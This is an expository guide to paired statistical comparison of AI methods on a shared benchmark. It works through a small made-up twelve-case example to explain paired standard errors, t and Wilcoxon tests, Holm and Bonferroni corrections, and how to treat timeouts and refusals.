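# Paired statistical comparison of two AI methods on a shared benchmark

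## What a comparison on a shared benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI methods, which can be models, prompts, agent set-ups (a model together with its tools and instructions) or forecasting procedures. When two methods answer the same benchmark, each prompt has two scores, one for each method. A paired comparison uses the difference between the two scores on each prompt. Medical researchers do much the same when they try two treatments on the same patients. Statistical comparison is still uncommon in AI evaluation. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

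### The results table

The analysis starts from a table with one row per run. A case is one prompt, question or task of the benchmark, and a run is one attempt by one method at one case, which yields one score. Each row needs a case identifier, the method, the generation settings (temperature, output limit, reasoning effort, system prompt, tools) and the score. If a method attempts each case several times, another column numbers the attempts. The top of such a table might look like this, with "S1" standing for a full description of the settings that the evaluator keeps elsewhere:

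| Case | Method | Settings | Run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | A | S1 | 1 | 3 |
| 01 | B | S1 | 1 | 2 |
| 02 | A | S1 | 1 | 5 |
| 02 | B | S1 | 1 | 3 |

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, uses nearly the same layout. It has columns for item, model and score, and optional columns for benchmark subset and attempt number. It has no column for settings, so an analyst has to add one or include the settings in the model's name.

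Published results seldom come in this form. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding individual results once they have computed the averages. Its remedy is OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 benchmark items, with each response stored alongside the configuration of the model that gave it.

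Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Only each model's overall accuracy was public, so Chandrahas had to invent question-level results that matched those accuracies and treat the models as if they had taken separate tests. Under that treatment, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small to distinguish from chance. A paired analysis might well have settled some of them, but outsiders couldn't run one without the real question-level results.

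The data set below is made up and small enough to check by hand. Methods A and B each attempt the same twelve cases once, and every answer gets a score from 0 to 10. The cases are sorted by B's score only to make the table easier to read.

| Case | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 02 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 03 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 04 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| 05 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| 06 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
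| 07 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 08 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| 09 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| 11 | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| 12 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Mean | 6.50 | 5.67 | +0.83 |

The last column holds the paired differences. Their average, 0.83, is the mean difference, and it equals the gap between the two means.

### What makes two results a pair

Two results form a pair when they come from the same case, under the same scoring rule, with generation settings that are identical except for what is being compared. For example, if A and B are two system prompts for one model, only the system prompt should differ.

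The case identifier links the two rows. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), a toolkit for building exam questions about MRI scans in multiple sclerosis, gives each question a stable identifier and uses it to join all answers, regardless of their position in the file. Suppose that, in the twelve-case example, case 01 is missing from A's log and a script matches the remaining rows by position. A's score on case 02 is then paired with B's score on case 01, and so on down the file. The eleven mismatched pairs give a mean difference of 1.45, whereas the eleven correctly matched pairs give 0.82, and the output would show no sign of the error.

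A file with all twelve rows in a different order is harder to catch, because the two averages do not depend on order and the mean difference stays at 0.83. The individual differences are meaningless, however, and every paired method depends on them.

In *MS-Exam-Gen*, the software retries an answer it cannot parse, up to a fixed limit, then keeps the row and marks it as a failure. Deleting the row would remove the pair from the comparison, and if a method tends to fail on hard cases, the deletions would inflate its score.

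Both methods have to be scored by the same rule because graders can score the same answer differently. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching against a reference answer at least in part, while 17.1% used a language model as judge. If exact matching graded A and a lenient judge graded B, the difference on each case would reflect the graders as well as the methods. Unequal settings confound the comparison in the same way. Outsiders often cannot check whether the scoring and settings were the same. For example, Chandrahas notes that the source of the nine MMLU accuracies does not disclose whether one team ran every model under one protocol or copied some figures from the vendors.

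Two results form a pair only if they come from the same case, and two different chemistry questions are separate cases even if they test the same reaction. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of one model scoring 50% on this year's exam and another scoring 60% on last year's. The second model may have scored higher because its exam was easier. If both models took the same exam, a difference in exam difficulty can't explain the ten-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence that the second model is better.

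### Why the observed gap is an estimate

On these runs, A averaged 0.83 points more than B. That difference is exact for the 24 recorded scores, but it is only an estimate of anything beyond them, because it could easily have come out differently. The benchmark's makers might have picked other cases, and Wang calls the resulting variation data noise. The methods might also have answered the same cases differently on another attempt, which is prediction noise. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes this run-to-run variation to how models sample their output, hardware, randomness in the test environment and the evaluation procedure itself. It objects that evaluators often treat models as if they always gave the same answer.

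Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts both kinds of noise into one model. A score is s = x + ε, where x is the method's average over endless attempts at the case and ε is the random deviation of a single attempt from that average. The cases are random draws from a much larger, unseen population. The target is the method's average over that population, which its average on the benchmark estimates. For two methods, the target is the difference between their population averages, and 0.83 is the estimate.

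Occasionally the questions are a sample from a population that actually exists. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small open models on 1,497 questions drawn at random, subject by subject, from the 12,032 in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The best model answered 29.1% correctly and the next 27.8%. Another random draw would have given somewhat different percentages and, with a gap of only 1.3 points, might have changed the order.

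The population is usually hypothetical. Bean and colleagues point out that the items in any benchmark are in effect a sample from a larger set of possible items, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, and 7.0% used it alone. The rest used whatever items were available, or selected them by some rule or for some purpose. An analyst who applies the usual formulas therefore assumes that the items behave like random draws.

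The supposition is still useful. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls the population a "question universe" and explains that, under this supposition, the original conclusions should generally hold on a new benchmark with the same spread of difficulty. But it also requires other assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists several, including that the evaluation data are independent of the models. If a method trained on the benchmark's cases, its score on them is a poor guide to its score on new ones.

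The result also applies only to populations that the benchmark's cases resemble. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so results on them would not predict performance on problems with large numbers. Adding more AIME problems would not help. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the general point that more items can improve precision within the tested operation without showing whether the result carries over to professional work.

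### Which method is better, in three senses

People who ask which of two methods is better may mean better on the benchmark's exact cases, better on cases like them, or better on more of the cases, and the answers can differ.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a guide to statistical models for AI evaluation. The announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. NIST compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

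Sometimes only the specific cases in the benchmark matter. Wang mentions a driving test whose questions are public, and a list of important open problems that someone wants solved. In such situations, only prediction noise counts. In the running example, A leads in the recorded results on the twelve cases, but with a single run per case we can't tell how much of that lead would remain if the same twelve were run again. For most benchmarks, people are interested in the skill behind the scores, so data noise counts as well.

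Unlike the mean, a count of wins ignores how large each difference is. A scores higher than B on eight of the twelve cases, lower on one, and the same on three. The two measures agree here but can disagree. If A were ahead by 1 point on eight out of ten cases and behind by 5 points on the other two, A would win 8 to 2 but have an average 0.2 points lower than B's.

The choice between the mean difference and the win rate depends on whether the size of a difference is meaningful. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting, compares systems by wins per question, counting a tie as half a win, because its two kinds of question have losses on different scales. Counted this way, A's win rate in the running example is 9.5 out of 12, or 79%. *Position* (2026), on claims to the state of the art, argues for win rates for a different reason. It accepts that averages help to identify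 good models, but says that when a benchmark's tasks are heterogeneous, a low win rate shows that the model with the best average ranks first because of a subset of them. The mean is more suitable when every lost point matters. A win rate on twelve cases is also a sample figure, so generalizing from it to similar cases still requires statistical inference.

### The basic statistical terms

The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples of cases and runs. Loosely, it is how far the estimate typically falls from its target. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. If a model has an even chance of answering each sampled question correctly, its score varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 5 questions, so a gap of 2 is not unusual.

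A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. With many cases, the 95% interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller gives an example in which the first of two fictional models scores 3.1 percentage points lower than the second on HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 questions, with a standard error of 2.1. The interval for the difference runs from −7.2 to +1.0, so the data are compatible with a clear deficit for the first model and also with a slight lead. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% rate describes a long series of such intervals, not any single one.

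The null hypothesis is the claim that a test is used to challenge, usually that there is no difference. For the mean difference between A and B, the null hypothesis is that the average over the whole population of cases is zero. This claim is about the population, not the twelve cases in the table, where the average is 0.83.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose a coin lands on the same side in nine of ten tosses. A fair coin gives a split at least that lopsided in 22 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so the p-value is about 0.02. People with statistical training often misread this as the probability that the coin is fair. A review of 55 studies with over 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, found this and similar errors in every group (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026, *Inferences of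 p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*). The calculation also assumes that every other assumption holds. One of these, Greenland and colleagues add, is that nobody chose which analysis to present after seeing the results.

The false positive rate is how often a test rejects a null hypothesis that is true. Analysts commonly set it at 5% and reject when the p-value is 0.05 or less. If someone entered the same model under two names and compared the entries on 100 fresh sets of cases, a sound test would find a difference about five times. The 5% rate applies to a single test, and a leaderboard involves many. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false positive in 19% of 2,000 repetitions.

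## The paired mean difference and what an unpaired test loses

A's average on the twelve cases is 0.83 points higher than B's. The standard error of this difference is 0.37 when the calculation uses the pairs. If the analyst ignores the pairs and treats the 24 scores as two separate groups, the standard error is 1.00, and A's lead could easily be due to chance.

### The standard error of a difference

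Variance measures how widely scores spread around their mean. It is the sum of the scores' squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of scores. A's squared distances add up to 69, so the variance of A's scores is 69/11, or 6.27. The variance of B's is 62.67/11, or 5.70.

Covariance measures whether two sets of scores vary together. For each case, we multiply A's score minus A's mean by B's score minus B's mean. The twelve products add up to 57, and dividing by 11 gives a covariance of 5.18. It is positive because both methods score below their own means on cases 01 to 04 and above them on cases 08 to 12. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives a correlation of 0.87, on a scale from −1 to 1.

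Now take the difference A − B. On each case, its distance from its own mean is A's distance minus B's distance. Since (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, adding up over the cases and dividing by 11 gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

For the twelve cases this is 6.27 + 5.70 − 2 × 5.18 = 1.61, the same as the variance of the A − B column computed directly. If the cases are independent, an average of n differences has 1/n of the variance of a single difference, so

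paired standard error = √(Var(A − B)/n) = √(1.61/12) = 0.366

The paired t statistic is the mean difference divided by this standard error, 0.833/0.366 = 2.28. If the true mean difference is zero and the differences are roughly normal, the statistic follows a t distribution with n − 1 = 11 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal because the standard error is estimated from only twelve differences, so the 95% interval extends 2.20 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

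The unpaired calculation has no covariance term. Its standard error is √((6.27 + 5.70)/12) = 0.999.

| | Paired | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Standard error | 0.366 | 0.999 |
| t | 2.28 | 0.83 |
| Degrees of freedom | 11 | 22 |
| p-value | 0.044 | 0.41 |
| 95% interval | 0.03 to 1.64 | −1.24 to 2.90 |

The paired result is still borderline, because the t-test gives a p-value just under 5% and another reasonable test gives one just over. The t-test assumes that the differences, not the scores, are roughly normal, which matters little with thousands of cases but can matter with twelve. Chandrahas's library has a test that does not need this assumption. If the two methods were interchangeable on every case, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. With twelve cases there are only 4,096 ways to assign the signs, so the library tries them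 all. In 304 of them the mean difference is at least 0.83 in either direction, which gives a p-value of 0.074.

Results can be borderline on large benchmarks too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Their scores differed by 0.46 points, and two standard paired tests gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054.

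### Why the covariance is usually positive

Some cases are hard for nearly every method, and some are easy for nearly all of them. In Miller's model, the covariance between two methods' scores comes entirely from their long-run averages on each case, because the random deviations of single attempts are unrelated between methods. The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. The random deviations still add to both variances, which weakens the correlation between single runs. Averaging several runs of each case reduces this effect.

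AI models have a fairly strong tendency to fail the same questions. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same 255 puzzles from an online forum. Of the 193 puzzles where no model had a technical error, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, but it failed 73% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol failed. Across all pairs of models, the correlation between failures ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 and was highest between two successive versions of Claude Sonnet. Kotawala found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

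If the two methods' scores are uncorrelated across cases, the covariance term is zero and the paired and unpaired standard errors are equal, so pairing adds no precision. In a small sample, pairing even widens the interval slightly, because the paired test has half the degrees of freedom. With twelve cases, its 95% interval extends 2.20 standard errors each way, against 2.07 for the unpaired test.

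A negative correlation between the two methods' scores makes the paired interval wider than the unpaired one. This could happen if one method were strong where the other was weak, as with a code model and a literature model on a benchmark that mixes the two subjects. In the running example, reversing the order of B's scores, so that B scores 9 on case 01 and 2 on case 12, leaves the mean difference at 0.83 but changes the correlation to −0.78 and raises the paired standard error to 1.33. The wider interval is the correct one because both methods answered the same cases, so the analyst should not switch to the unpaired formula to get a narrower interval.

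Negative correlations are uncommon in practice. Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, notes that researchers often compare small variants of one method, which tend to succeed and fail together. Much AI work also compares such variants. For example, A might be B with a revised prompt.

### How many cases pairing saves

The variance of the difference is 11.97 without the covariance term and 1.61 with it, a ratio of about 7.5. An unpaired design would therefore need about 7.5 times as many cases for the same precision, or around 90 for each method instead of the 12 that both methods share. When the two methods' scores have equal variances, the ratio is 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the scores.

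The running example favours pairing more than most real comparisons do. Kotawala made 40 pairwise comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks and calculated how many questions each comparison needed. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired design. This ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and closely followed 1/(1 − r).

An evaluator can use the same variance to plan a benchmark. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ at the 5% level, the approximate number of cases is

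n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(A − B)/δ²

With the paired variance of 1.61 from the running example, detecting a difference of one point takes about 13 shared cases. With the unpaired variance of 11.97, it takes about 94 cases per method.

Miller illustrates the benefit of pairing with two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. The paper puts the variance of the difference at 1/9, down from 1/6 without pairing, and concludes that detecting a gap of three percentage points takes about 969 questions. The 1/9 is an arithmetic slip. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. Pairing therefore halves the variance in this example, and about 727 questions are enough.

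Sample-size calculators are another source of mistakes. Many handle only unpaired designs, and a user might try to correct their output by multiplying it by 1 − r. Kotawala tested this shortcut for two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. The correct answer is 1,028 questions, but the shortcut gave 515 with three of the five formulas and tools tested. Those three use the variance of only one method's scores, whereas the variance of a difference depends on the variances of both.

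Even with pairing, many benchmarks are too small to reliably detect the gaps on their leaderboards. In 11 of Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the benchmark had too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed. These 11 included all seven comparisons with gaps of two points or less.

### Why overlapping error bars do not show equality

Papers and leaderboards often print a separate error bar for each method, and readers check whether the bars overlap. In the running example, the separate 95% intervals are 4.9 to 8.1 for A and 4.2 to 7.2 for B. They overlap so much that each mean lies inside the other method's interval, yet the 95% interval for the paired difference excludes zero.

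The overlap rule is wrong even for separate groups. Suppose two independent averages each have a margin of error of ±1.0. Their variances add, so the margin for the difference is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, not 2.0. If the averages are 1.5 apart, their error bars overlap, but the difference is still significant at the 5% level. Nicholls showed scientists a chart like this in several informal polls, and a large majority wrongly concluded that the two methods were statistically equivalent. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the overlap rule among common misreadings of confidence intervals.

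*Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a better rule of thumb for separate groups. Two means with similar standard errors, each based on at least ten measurements, differ significantly if they are more than about three standard errors apart. This rule does not apply to paired data such as A and B, whose means are only about 1.2 of their separate standard errors apart.

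For paired data, the separate bars leave out the correlation. Nicholls shows that, depending on the correlation, the standard error of the difference can range from the difference between the two separate standard errors to their sum. In the running example those limits are 0.03 and 1.41, and the actual value is 0.366. So if two bars don't overlap, the methods differ significantly whatever the correlation. If they do overlap, the reader usually needs the standard error of the difference to tell whether the methods differ significantly.

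Wang points out that one table in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models gives unpaired 95% intervals of around 7 points, so an unpaired comparison requires a gap of roughly 10 points, and many of the gaps in the table are smaller. On HumanEval, a model with 50% accuracy would need a lead of about 11 points in an unpaired test but only about 8 in a paired one.

### Miller's two-model comparison

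Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends the paired standard error for comparing language models. The technique is old, as is the paired t-test, but Miller set it out for AI evaluation and proposed that papers report the difference between the models, the paired standard error and the correlation alongside each model's score.

The paper's example is a choice between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. MATH is a set of mathematics problems, and MGSM contains school mathematics questions in several languages.

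| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference (standard error) | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 (0.7) | +1.2 to +3.8 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to +1.0 | 0.64 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to +0.7 | 0.37 |

Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of the three benchmarks, and by larger margins than Galleon's win on MATH, but only the MATH result is statistically significant. The confidence intervals for the other two differences include zero, so counting benchmark wins would favour Dreadnought even though the evidence for it is weaker.

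Galleon's lead on MATH would be significant even without pairing, since the unpaired standard error is about 1.0. On MGSM, the result depends on clustering. Each question appears in many languages, and Miller's standard errors account for the similarity between translations. Without this adjustment, Dreadnought's lead there would also be significant. The HumanEval row is inconsistent, because separate standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 with a correlation of 0.64 imply a paired standard error of 2.6, not 2.1. The interval includes zero with either value. The example shows why differences need standard errors, but pairing does not change the verdict here.

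### Six models on the same questions

Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six open models on MMLU-Pro shows the effect of pairing with real data. It began with an analysis of variance, a single test of whether the six models differ at all. The test's statistic, F, compares the variation between the models' averages with the remaining variation. If the analysis ignores which question each answer belongs to, the remaining variation includes differences in question difficulty. Blocking by question, which extends pairing to more than two methods, removes those differences. With two methods, the F from this blocked analysis is the square of the paired t statistic.

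Blocking by individual question reduced the leftover variance by about a third, raised F from 2.90 to 4.45, and lowered the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005. Blocking by subject alone raised F only to 3.07. Every model answered questions in every subject, so removing the subject averages does little for a comparison between models.

Pairing made less difference to the fifteen comparisons between two models. The same five happened to be significant at the 5% level with and without it. The paired standard errors were only about a fifth smaller, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. The comparison closest to becoming significant through pairing was between Yi-6B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, whose gap of 2.5 points has a p-value of about 0.13 without pairing and 0.051 with it. For models like these, pairing is a moderate improvement, and it required no extra data because the results were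 already paired.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Testing more pairs of models at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false positive. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equal models, that chance was 19% across the six pairwise tests. It would have been 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, if the tests had been independent. The simulated figure was lower because tests that share a model tend to produce false positives together.

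The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It reduced the simulated rate to 4.2%. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer null hypotheses. To apply it to m tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
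3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off. That result and all later ones are not significant.

To see why this works, suppose that k of the m null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first rejects a true one, it has already rejected at most m − k false ones, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%. The tests need not be independent, which is useful because leaderboard comparisons share models and questions.

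These are the five smallest p-values among Mandujano Reyes's fifteen paired tests:

| Models | Gap (points) | p-value | Holm cut-off | Significant after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | <0.001 | 0.0033 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.0036 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.0038 | Yes |
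| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.0042 | No |
| Yi-6B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | 0.0045 | No |

Three of the five remain significant under Holm's correction, and the same three do under the Bonferroni correction, which uses a single cut-off of 0.0033. The two corrections can differ, however. When Mandujano Reyes analyzed the same data with a statistical model covering all six language models at once, the third-smallest p-value was 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni cut-off but below Holm's 0.0038.

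The correction depends on which comparisons count as one family. A ranking of ten models implies nine comparisons between neighbours or 45 between all pairs. Kotawala declares the family before looking at any p-values. An analyst who runs every comparison and reports only the interesting ones should still correct for all of them. A study with one planned comparison, such as a new prompt against the old one, needs no correction.

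### When only the totals are public

Without question-level results, an outsider can't calculate the covariance and usually falls back on the unpaired standard error, which needs only the two accuracies and the number of questions. Chandrahas used this approach to compare the nine MMLU scores, with Holm's correction over all 36 pairs. Only three gaps were not significant, those between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo (1.3 points), Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3 70B (1.0), and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.8). All three had a corrected p-value of 0.065.

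Chandrahas treats three as an upper bound because models tend to miss the same questions, so a paired test would have smaller standard errors and could only make more of the gaps significant. This is reasonable as long as the correlations are positive, and the totals limit how negative they can be.

The two best models score 89.9% and 89.1% on 14,042 questions. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 0.37 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 before correction. If the models never missed the same question, they would disagree on 21% of the questions, and the correlation between their scores would be −0.12. If the weaker model missed every question that the stronger one missed, they would disagree on only 0.8%, and the correlation would be 0.96. Kotawala gives the general formula for these limits. In this example, the limits put the paired standard error between 0.08 and 0.39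 points, so the unpaired standard error is close to the worst case.

Wang offers a rule of thumb for estimating the true value within such a range. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's own accuracy. Here that is 0.25 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. As one of the last three results in Holm's order, the gap would have a cut-off of at least 0.05/3, or 0.017, and the p-value is well below that. So the lead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o on MMLU was probably more than sampling noise, despite Chandrahas's result. This conclusion assumes a typical correlation, and only the question-level results could confirm it.

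An outsider should therefore first ask for the question-level results. If they are unavailable, the unpaired interval is a cautious answer, and anyone who bases an estimate on an assumed correlation should state the assumption. For graded scores, the limits in Nicholls's paper serve the same purpose as Kotawala's if each method's standard error is public.

### Joining the two tables

A paired analysis needs one row per case, with both scores in it. To build this table, the analyst joins the two result files on the case identifier. Matching rows by position instead can distort the standard error. If someone sorts each method's file by score before pasting the columns side by side, A's lowest score is paired with B's lowest, and so on up to the highest. In the running example, the mean difference is still 0.83, but the standard error shrinks from 0.366 to 0.167 and t rises to 5.0, which makes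 a borderline result look overwhelming.

When two result files are joined on the case identifier, many programs by default drop any case that appears in only one file, without a warning. Repeated runs can also create too many rows. If each method attempted every case three times, a join on the case identifier alone matches each run of A with each run of B, which makes nine rows per case, or 108 for twelve cases. A test that treats these rows as independent pairs will greatly overstate the precision. Averaging each method's runs on each case before the join avoids this.

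A fixed list of identifiers makes both errors easy to detect, because after a join the analyst can check that every identifier on the list appears exactly once. Sharma and colleagues froze such a list for their 255 puzzles before running the models.

### Cases that one method did not finish

Dropping the cases on which a method times out, refuses to answer or returns nothing tends to inflate its score. Sharma and colleagues measured this effect using software that stopped any call after 600 seconds. Two models, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7, each exceeded that limit on 20 puzzles. With failed attempts left out, Kimi K3's accuracy was 65.0% and Grok 4.7's was 55.0%. These figures fell to 62.9% and 50.6% after the researchers re-ran failed puzzles and recovered 12 results for Kimi K3 and 26 for Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7's drop of 4.4 points is larger than many gaps between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

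In a small data set, dropping one case can change the conclusion. If A had timed out on case 07, the only case where B did better, dropping that case would have left none in B's favor.

| Treatment of case 07 | Mean difference | Standard error | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finishes and scores 4 | 0.83 | 0.366 | 2.28 | 0.044 |
| Case dropped | 1.09 | 0.285 | 3.83 | 0.003 |
| A scores 0 for the timeout | 0.50 | 0.645 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

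Dropping the case where A failed removes the only evidence against A, which biases the comparison in A's favor. Scoring the case as zero counts the failure against A, and the single large difference also inflates the standard error.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, follows the zero rule. In its original run, 41 of 4,012 responses were blank, and the human graders gave all of them zero. This is sensible if the method caused the failure, since a user would also have received no answer. It is harder to defend if something else may have caused it. Four of the blank responses came from requests that failed because an expected answer field was missing, and the cause is not fully clear from the logs.

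Refusals raise the same problem. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models as graders, one model declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test while another declined none of them. If the two were compared only on the items both answered, the first model's refusals would determine which items counted. The study therefore adds worst-case bounds, which assume the most and least favourable values for each missing result. For the timeout on case 07, A's score could be anything from 0 to 10, so the mean difference over the twelve cases lies between 0.50 and 1.33. A stays ahead whatever the missing score, but at the lower bound its lead is far from statistically significant. With many missing cases, the bounds become too wide to be useful.

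Evaluators should decide how to score failures before anyone sees the scores. Timeouts and refusals under the agreed settings count as the method's own failures and get the lowest score. If the network or evaluation software caused the failure, the evaluator reruns the case under the same settings. If the cause is unknown, the analyst can report the result both ways, with the lowest score and with a rerun, along with the number of failures for each method.

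## How the Wilcoxon signed-rank test works and what it assumes

The paired t-test, which assumes that the paired differences are roughly normal, gave a p-value of 0.044 for the twelve cases. Researchers who doubt this assumption often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead, which ranks the differences by size and works with the ranks. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) reports that, in surveys of information retrieval, the study of search systems, about 25% of papers use the Wilcoxon test and about 65% use the t-test.

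The Wilcoxon test assumes that the paired differences are symmetric about zero under the null hypothesis, but they do not need to be normally distributed. If they are skewed, the test can reject the null hypothesis far too often even when the two methods have the same true average, and a larger benchmark makes this worse.

### From differences to signed ranks

The twelve-case example has zeros and differences of equal size, which require extra rules. The six cases below have neither and are scored on a scale from 0 to 100.

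| Case | A − B | Absolute difference | Rank | Signed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +6 | 6 | 4 | +4 |
| b | −3 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| c | +20 | 20 | 6 | +6 |
| d | +1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| e | +14 | 14 | 5 | +5 |
| f | +4 | 4 | 3 | +3 |

The procedure is:

1. Take the absolute value of each difference.
2. Rank the absolute values from smallest (rank 1) to largest (rank n).
3. Give each rank the sign of its difference.
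4. Add up the positive ranks to get W⁺.

Here W⁺ = 4 + 6 + 1 + 5 + 3 = 19. The only negative difference has rank 2, so W⁻ = 2. Six ranks always total 21, so either sum determines the other, and software may report W⁺, W⁻ or the smaller of the two.

### The null distribution

Under the null hypothesis, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size. The six ranks therefore have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely sign patterns. Three give a W⁻ of 2 or less: no negative rank, only rank 1 negative, or only rank 2 negative. Three mirror-image patterns are just as extreme in B's favour, so the two-sided p-value is 6/64, or 0.094.

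Listing every pattern soon becomes impractical, but a recursion gives the counts. Let c(n, w) be the number of sign patterns for which the positive ranks among 1 to n add up to w. The largest rank, n, is either negative or positive. If it is negative, the other ranks must supply the whole of w. If it is positive, they must supply w − n. So

c(n, w) = c(n − 1, w) + c(n − 1, w − n)

The recursion starts from c(0, 0) = 1, with every other count for n = 0 equal to zero. The first few values are:

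| n | w = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 32 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 64 |

For example, c(5, 5) = c(4, 5) + c(4, 0) = 2 + 1 = 3. The positive ranks in the three patterns are 5 alone, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3.

With five cases, the most extreme result is that all five differences have the same sign, which happens in 2 of the 32 possible sign patterns. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 0.0625, so the test cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, even if A leads by 50 points on every case. With six cases it can, but only if all six differences have the same sign (p = 2/64, or 0.031).

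For larger n, software usually replaces the exact counts with a normal approximation. Under the null hypothesis, rank k contributes either k or 0 to W⁺ with equal probability, so its contribution has a mean of k/2 and a variance of k²/4. The ranks from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 and their squares to n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6. Therefore

mean of W⁺ = n(n + 1)/4

variance of W⁺ = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24
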